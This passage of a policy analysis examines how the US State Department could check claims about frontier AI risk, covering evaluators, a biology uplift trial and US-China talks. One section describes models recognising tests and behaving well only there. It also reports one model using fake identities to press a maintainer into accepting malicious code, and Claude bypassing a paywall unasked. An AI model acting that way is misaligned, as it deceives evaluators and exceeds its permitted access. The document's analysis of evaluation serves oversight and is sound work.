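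Those results would still help an inspectorate decide where to inspect first, but without an inspectorate the United States would have a list of suspects and no agreed way to clear the innocent ones.

Nobody could be sure of the 90 percent and 1 percent figures either. Seismologists learned to measure Soviet explosions by studying explosions of known size, but only a handful of biological weapons programs are well documented, and most of those are decades old. A government with something to hide would also control much of the data the system received.

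#### The event in Geneva

The department had a chance to address these problems on December 15, 2025, when Under Secretary DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event during the treaty's annual meeting. Officials from the Departments of War (the former Defense Department), Energy, and Health and Human Services joined him.

DiNanno's claims were much more modest than the president's. He thought AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. It might also "possibly support eventual verification measures". He discussed verification itself in his last paragraph, but did not mention AI there.

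The announcement was a retreat, as The Trench says, but it was also more technically accurate. Software already screens DNA orders, and "possibly" is about the right word for the rest. Someone who understood the subject had probably worked on the speech, though outsiders can't tell whether that person was at State or at another agency.

During the questions, a representative of a nongovernmental organization asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, establish that it worked, and keep states from losing confidence in it. The speakers avoided all three questions. The Energy Department's scientific adviser had come closest to an answer in his talk, when he warned that AI tools keep changing and that someone has to keep them reliable, which makes data quality critical.

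In March 2026 DiNanno again promised more, telling the Senate that he wanted the system in the very near term. The treaty's working group had three weeks of meetings scheduled for that year, at which the United States could have presented a design. It is unclear whether the United States has one, and so far it has publicly offered only a list of possible uses.

### The "kill switch" cable

In 2026 the department had to answer technical claims from allies. On June 12 the Trump administration, citing national security, barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models Anthropic offered. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to identify foreign users. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the episode proved that the United States had a kill switch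 and was willing to use it.

In a July 16 cable, Secretary Rubio told diplomats to reply, "There is no government 'magic button.'" According to The Jerusalem Post, he also wanted them to explain that neither "pausing narrow uses" nor asking for a month of testing before release is a kill switch.

Whether that is true depends on where a model runs. Customers of the most advanced American models usually don't have a copy. They send requests over the internet to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, which can refuse them at any time. The government can order that company to stop, so it doesn't need a button of its own. But anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights can keep running it whatever the government decides.

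Rubio was therefore right that no official has a switch on his desk, but Washington could still cut off the Europeans' access at short notice, as they feared and as it had just done. Calling the order "narrow" was also odd, since it ended in a worldwide suspension.

A diplomat who understood this could have usefully discussed how much notice customers would get, which services would keep running, and whether an ally could hold a copy of a model under agreed security rules. Anyone relying only on the talking points would have been denying something the host's engineers had watched happen.

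The cable also stated that American firms could build infrastructure with secure supply chains "that minimize backdoor risk". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, so this assurance did not answer the complaint about access. A host government would also want an independent test to support it. When Reuters asked about the cable, the White House referred the question to the State Department, which pointed to an editorial by its under secretary for economic affairs, Jacob Helberg. Helberg called efforts to replace American technology "backward and counterproductive". That argument is about trade and does not address who controls the servers.

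### "Super intelligence"

The department's next instruction on AI was to call it "super intelligence". On September 22, 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that he was officially renaming artificial intelligence because the old name made it sound "fake". The same day, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary, emailed the bureau that handles the United Nations to change every reference in its documents and positions, Lee (2026) reported in *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*. The October cable extended the rule to the whole department but exempted legal language and historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman.

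The speed suggests that nobody asked a specialist, who would have seen a problem because AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more intelligent than people. Much of the argument over AI risk is about whether and when such a system will exist, and whether anyone could control it.

If an embassy reports that a foreign minister "fears losing control of SI", the minister may be worried about a future machine that its makers can't control, or about a tax office chatbot that gives wrong answers. The first worry may call for an international agreement, and the second for a better contractor. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by naming the model and what it did. But because of the exception for legal texts, a negotiator may have to discuss "SI" and sign a document about "AI" on the same day.

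### Who runs the talks with China

The United States soon used the new vocabulary in its AI negotiations with China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term.

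Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the public face of the talks. He worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) described those present as economic officials. On November 10 he announced that the two countries expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

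The Treasury has led the American side in practice, though no public announcement seems to name a formal head. But at the previous US-China talks on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, a White House official and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the US delegation together. The 2025 layoffs reportedly included all five civil servants in that envoy's office.

There are decent reasons to use Bessent. He already handled the trade negotiations with Beijing, he has the president's confidence, and Chinese officials know he can deliver. An arms control expert without these advantages might understand AI models better and achieve less. But the Treasury specializes in finance, and the agenda now includes how to test AI models. American negotiators will have to judge whether a Chinese test is any good, and how much they can say about an American test without teaching others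 how to get around it.

Who advises department officials on claims about AI is not public. CAISI, the government's AI tester, would be the natural choice. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would qualify.

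The State Department has run a similar channel since 1988, a center in Washington that exchanges arms control notifications with Moscow at all hours. Treaties specify what each side must report and in what form, so the duty officer seldom has to decide whether a message makes technical sense. An AI alert would have no set form yet. The officer would have to know whom to call, and that person would need the developer's records to check the claim.

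In 2024, Gladstone had recommended preparing for this with an agreed list of warning signs for AI incidents and contingency plans based on specific scenarios. The government has not said that it has drawn up either.

The meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 did not settle these questions in public. Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement. American and Chinese officials may therefore remember it differently. Even a written version would need to define "involved", since an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is involved only in a weak sense.

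## Who can check a claim about frontier AI risk

Some of the technical claims that American officials hear in the AI talks with China, or from companies and allies, are easy to check. An embassy officer can look up a model's score on a public test in a few minutes. Other claims may be impossible to check for now, such as a government's promise that no laboratory in its country is secretly training a more powerful model.

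### Five kinds of claim

Most frontier AI risk claims concern one of five things.

| Claim about | Evidence | Access needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Results on tests and real tasks | The model, preferably before release and without safeguards | Designing and running AI tests |
| How much it helps a malicious user | Trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't | The model without safeguards, volunteers and months of time | Statistics and knowledge of the weapon |
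| Whether it acts against instructions | Staged tests, and records of ordinary use | The model, the developer's logs and details of its training | AI research, including how tests go wrong |
| How fast a rival is advancing | Tests of released models; data on chips, staff and unreleased models | A company's internal data or, for a foreign rival, intelligence | Forecasting, and experience of how AI laboratories work |
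| Whether an agreement could be verified | Trials in which someone tries to cheat | Data centers, chips and records on both sides | Computer hardware, inspections and treaty language |

The department could hire people with most of these skills. But companies and foreign governments control most of the access to evidence, so even a good team could lack what it needed.

Outsiders can most easily check what a model can do when its developer has published the weights, because anyone with enough computers can test it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, as Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter to the White House. An American diplomat could give those evaluations to a foreign minister choosing between American and Chinese models. The minister might object that the US government was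 evaluating a competitor of its own companies, but the minister's engineers could test the same models themselves. They would have more trouble checking an American model whose weights are secret. They could use only the version on sale, and if it refused a dangerous task, they could not tell whether it lacked the ability or its safeguards had stopped it.

Claims that an agreement could be verified are the hardest to check, partly because the promises are vague. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify. She thinks outside investigators should produce more evidence before anyone discusses auditing.

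If two governments signed a treaty promising to slow AI development "until it is safe", inspectors could not tell whether either had broken it. If the governments instead promised not to train any model with more than a set number of operations before a certain date, inspectors would at least know what to count. They would still have to find every large data center and trust its records. Such a plan would need to be tested against people trying to cheat, as would President Trump's proposal to use AI to verify the biological weapons ban.

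### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Diplomats are likely to hear the claim that AI could help an amateur make a virus, and an unusually good experiment has tested it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which was the largest public trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 beginners worked alone with harmless materials on five laboratory tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked.

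Few people in either group completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

A company could tell a diplomat that this trial found no significant benefit from AI. An official who wanted strict controls could reply that the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both statements would be true, and the diplomat would have to ask questions to understand how.

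| Question | Answer | Who could judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | A literate diplomat |
| How many succeeded? | Four with AI, five without | A literate diplomat |
| Which models did they use? | The leading Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models of mid-2025 | A literate diplomat |
| Were the safeguards on? | No safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests | A literate diplomat |
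| Who paid? | An AI industry group and two charitable funders | A literate diplomat |
| Could the trial have detected a real benefit? | Only a large one, and not reliably | A statistician |
| Does one estimate for all the tasks make sense? | The researchers thought so, but did that analysis afterward | A statistician |
| Would the same skills produce a weapon? | The trial could not show this | A biological weapons specialist |
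| Would newer models help more? | Unknown without another trial | AI researchers and biologists together |

#### Size and uncertainty

A technically literate diplomat should be suspicious of a result that depends on nine people. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI raising it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

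The researchers had expected many more successes. They chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore falls well short of showing that AI made no difference, and an officer who knows this can stop a company from overstating the result.

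To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Judging this result takes a specialist, who would ask whether the tasks are similar enough to combine and how much the answer depends on the model's assumptions. The specialist might also ask why the figure for the whole central sequence, 1.32, is lower than the estimate for a single typical task, since small gains on consecutive steps usually multiply.

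#### Models, safeguards and money

The trial used the best models available when it began and added GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended. The models included Anthropic's Opus 4, and by the autumn of 2026 the company had reached Opus 5.5. A diplomat who cites the trial as evidence about current models is therefore relying on old data.

The researchers were right to switch off the classifiers to find out what the models could do, but the trial may therefore overstate the help an ordinary customer would get. They also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real amateur would have to find. Other features may have understated the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in AI use, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. (Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.) Only someone who knows the field could guess how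 these effects balance out.

The industry money came from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies. The other funders were Sentinel Bio, which pays for work on biological threats, and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, and employees of several AI companies gave advice on the trial. But the researchers registered their main comparison in advance, and the staff who scored the work did not know who had used AI. These safeguards would have made it hard for a funder to distort the result, though a funder could still decline to pay for the next trial.

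#### A bigger effect on a computer

Another experiment seems to contradict this one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those without it. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, so beginners with AI were about three and a half times as accurate.

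That is still a large gain, but answering questions on a computer is not laboratory work. A diplomat who hears "four times better at biology" could ask, without any scientific training, what was four times higher and whether the test involved any work in a lab.

### Who holds the evidence

Diplomats could take a technical opinion from five main sources. This was roughly their position in late 2026.

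| Source | Staff | Access | Incentives | What diplomats can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The most specialists | Everything about their own models | Selling models, and shaping the rules for them | Public reports, and more if the company chooses |
| National Security Agency (NSA) and other defense agencies | Number of AI testers not public | Models that companies volunteer, plus intelligence on rivals | Protecting American computers and breaking into foreign ones | Classified findings, if the agency agrees |
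| CAISI | "Tiny", with no permanent head | Models from five companies, some before release | Keeping the companies' cooperation and White House support | Little in public; rules for sharing with diplomats not known |
| UK AI Security Institute | Better funded than CAISI | Leading models, by agreement with companies | Keeping that access and serving British policy | Published research; anything else needs British consent |
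| Independent evaluators such as METR | The equivalent of about 2.5 people on its largest recent company assessment | Varies by company, up to something like an employee's | Keeping access and a reputation for rigor | Public reports, minus what companies redact |

Risk reports vary in quality, even within one company. Early in 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged that it generally presented the evidence clearly. Two months later METR (2026) was much harsher about an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research, which relied on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. A literate diplomat could have spotted one of METR's reasons, the sample size, but few diplomats would know its earlier research on how badly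 people answer this sort of survey, which was another reason.

#### The National Security Agency

The NSA collects foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks. An executive order of June 2, 2026 made the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for a secret process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Budd, the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

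The Treasury is one of the three, but the State Department is not. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so its negotiators may be able to get the results more easily than diplomats could. Even full access would cover only part of the problem, because this process deals with hacking. Negotiators would not learn from it whether a model can help with a biological virus or would ignore an instruction to stop.

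In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The official did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing program. The White House finalized the rules for that program the same month but had still not published them in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A diplomat would therefore have had no published rules to give a European official who asked how the United States tests its models.

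#### CAISI

On paper, CAISI is the obvious adviser for the State Department. It is a civilian body that already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that the new agreements let developers supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can therefore look for abilities that ordinary customers never see.

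The center's position weakened soon afterward. In June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center, and Budd wrote to ask that the center keep publishing where possible. In July its director resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

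The center has an operating budget of $15 million, which the think tank IFP considers far too small for its duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that more money might not be enough, because no law sets out those duties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the center in law. Until that bill or a similar one becomes law, a president can change what CAISI does and whom it tells.

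### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work in 2026 shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot from a company's internal data but may be able to share little of what it learns. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The answer matters to diplomats because if a laboratory improves its models twice as fast, governments have half as long to agree on rules for each new one.

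In July METR (2026) tried to estimate the effect on individual researchers from the outside. One simple version of the calculation is:

U = M^β

U is how many times more productive the researchers become, M is how many times more code they produce, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before they had AI. If they spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

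But AI may write more code than a job needs. If half of the new code were padding, M would be 4 and U would be 2. METR acknowledged that new code might not be worth as much as old code and that Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of the question.

Anthropic then gave METR internal access. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal records and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

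Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a score combining many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. The figures cover well-defined tasks that someone can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

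The conclusion also rests on evidence that the public can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could say where this affected its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment about the redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

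That reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and a government that wants AI to develop more slowly shouldn't want them published. But commercial secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

There are some reasons to trust METR. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also admitted that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they expected to.

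Anthropic's August report shows why access to a company's private information matters. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. The public sentence was defensible, but a diplomat who repeated it to a foreign government would have made the company sound surer than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. The review also said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

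### When a model recognizes a test

METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. Even when evaluators do test a model, it may recognize the test and behave differently.

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and clean up their exhaust only while it lasted. Tests of AI models can mislead regulators in a similar way, even if nobody intends the deception. Developers train models to do well in situations that often resemble tests, and a model can learn to behave well mainly in those. Cotra makes a related point about the scores that companies publish for good behavior, which may only mean that the model was trained to pass.

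Suppose a model breaks its instructions in one of every 100 ordinary tasks, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and follows its instructions perfectly in those. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tests should expect to see one violation, instead of the ten it would expect if the model behaved as it does in ordinary tasks. The testers could correct for this if they knew the 90 percent figure, but they may not know it, because a model can recognize a test without giving any sign.

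Alarming results about a model's ability are more reliable than reassuring ones, because a model that solves a hard problem in a test can certainly solve it, while one that fails may have held back. Bad behavior in a test is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. A defender of the model could say that it thought the whole situation was an exercise.

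Records of ordinary use are better evidence on this point. Anthropic confirmed that Claude, without being asked, got around a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia during an internal statistics project. This was not a test, so the behavior can't be explained by Claude recognizing one. But the developer usually holds such records and decides whether anyone else sees them.

A diplomat with some technical knowledge can ask whether the testers looked for signs that the model had detected the test and whether they compared the results with its behavior in ordinary use, but judging the answers requires someone who has run such tests.

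### Depending on industry or on defense agencies

AI companies have reasons both to alarm governments and to reassure them. Warnings like those in the Gladstone report can serve a company's interests, while reassurance keeps customers and holds off restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, a month after the company told the public that the acceleration was still less than twofold. Both statements may have been sincere, but a diplomat can't correct for a company's bias by assuming that it always exaggerates or always downplays the risk.

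The defense agencies don't sell models, and they know far more than companies do about what foreign laboratories and hackers are doing. They should be better judges of how fast China is advancing. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, so a model that is very good at hacking is useful to it as well as worrying. Its officials may want to keep the model's hacking ability secret when diplomats need to discuss it.

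Secrecy also creates practical problems. A diplomat can't show a classified finding to a country without clearance, and outside scientists can't find the mistakes in it, which was also a problem with the intelligence on Iraq's aluminum tubes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes changes to the June order, objects to accepting what AI produces on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to an intelligence agency's conclusions about AI.

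The secrecy may be growing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's efforts to a "secret regulatory regime". If the government is quietly persuading companies to delay models, American diplomats could mistakenly tell other countries that no such controls exist.

Dependence on industry is easier to manage than dependence on the NSA. Rivals, academics and groups like METR can challenge a company's public claims, and a diplomat can quote both the claims and the challenges, whereas few people can challenge an NSA finding. But a company can refuse to answer questions, and the State Department has no power to compel it.

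AI companies and defense agencies are not fully independent sources. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that companies were working with the administration on secret safety measures while pitching ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts. If a company and a defense agency both say that a model is safe, the diplomat should ask whether the agency ran its own tests or read the company's results.

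A civilian evaluator removes some of this dependence. CAISI does not sell models or attack networks. But it tests American models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. It has also been under closer White House control since June. METR can speak more freely, and it published criticism of Anthropic while relying on the company for access. However, it cannot publish what Anthropic redacts. METR also says on its website that several of the largest AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

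Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what a good evaluator needs, including expertise and no equity in the company it examines. The standards are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and chose the organizations that would meet them. An evaluator would be in a stronger position if a law gave it access and let it share its findings with other parts of the government, but no law does either for CAISI.

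### What the State Department could do

#### A small specialist team

The cheapest useful step would be to hire about six people who can question evaluators. The department budgets roughly $290,000 for each new civil service post, so six would cost about $1.7 million a year. At least one should have trained large models, and the others should cover statistics, biological weapons, computer hardware and inspections. They would not run their own tests of frontier models, which would cost far more.

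The department's intelligence bureau would be a good place for a team that checks claims about frontier AI risk, since its analysts were able to disagree with other agencies about Iraq's aluminum tubes. If the team joined the Bureau of Emerging Threats, it would work for officials who also have to promote American AI abroad. Either bureau would struggle to recruit because AI companies pay much more than the civil service, so the department would probably have to accept people who stay only a few years.

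#### Staff on loan from CAISI

A tester on loan would know which results are reliable and whom to call about the rest. Borrowing two for a year would cost about $580,000 at the department's rate, whichever agency paid. But CAISI's entire operating budget would cover only about 50 people at that rate, even if it spent nothing on computers, so the loss of two would be noticeable.

Staff on loan from CAISI would also be in an awkward position if the department wanted to challenge CAISI's conclusions. As with the nuclear laboratories, the department would need either some influence over the lender or its own staff who could assess the lender's work. It has little influence over CAISI, so loans would work best alongside a permanent team.

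#### Guaranteed access to test results

The department has no publicly known right to see the government's tests of AI models. A written agreement could give a few cleared officials the results from CAISI and the NSA before any negotiation that depends on them. The officials would need the methods as well as the scores, including whether the safeguards were on and whether the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

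This would cost very little beyond clearances and secure offices, though no official estimate exists. The obstacle is that companies hand over models on the understanding that few people will see the details, and each new reader increases the risk of a leak. An agreement between agencies would last only as long as their leaders wanted it to. Congress could make it permanent by adding a few lines to the bill that would put CAISI into law, though the NSA's results would need a separate provision.

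Congress can also get evidence by subpoena. Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic and thinks lawmakers should see METR's full report. A committee that obtained this evidence could share what it learned with the department, although that would settle only one dispute at a time.

#### A second opinion

The UK AI Security Institute could look at the same evidence and tell the department where it disagrees. Its opinion would carry weight with other governments, which may suspect an American agency of protecting American companies. But the British government has its own interests, and an American order like the one in June that barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models could also cut off the institute's access, unless the order exempted the institute.

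A second opinion is also less useful if it comes from the same few people. METR is a partner of the British institute, and a senior author on the biology trial works at METR. Such overlap may be unavoidable in so small a field, but the department should ask who did the work before it treats two reports as independent.

The department could also pay for an assessment itself. METR's study of Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, which would cost about $150,000 at the department's rate, and under $500,000 even if AI specialists cost three times as much. The department could afford that, since it has spent $250,000 on a single AI report. But money would not have gotten METR the data if Anthropic had refused to share it.

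An assessment on that scale takes months, and an allied institute would probably need days just to get permission to share a finding. Neither would help much if an urgent warning came over the new incident line with China, and people already at the department would have to judge it.
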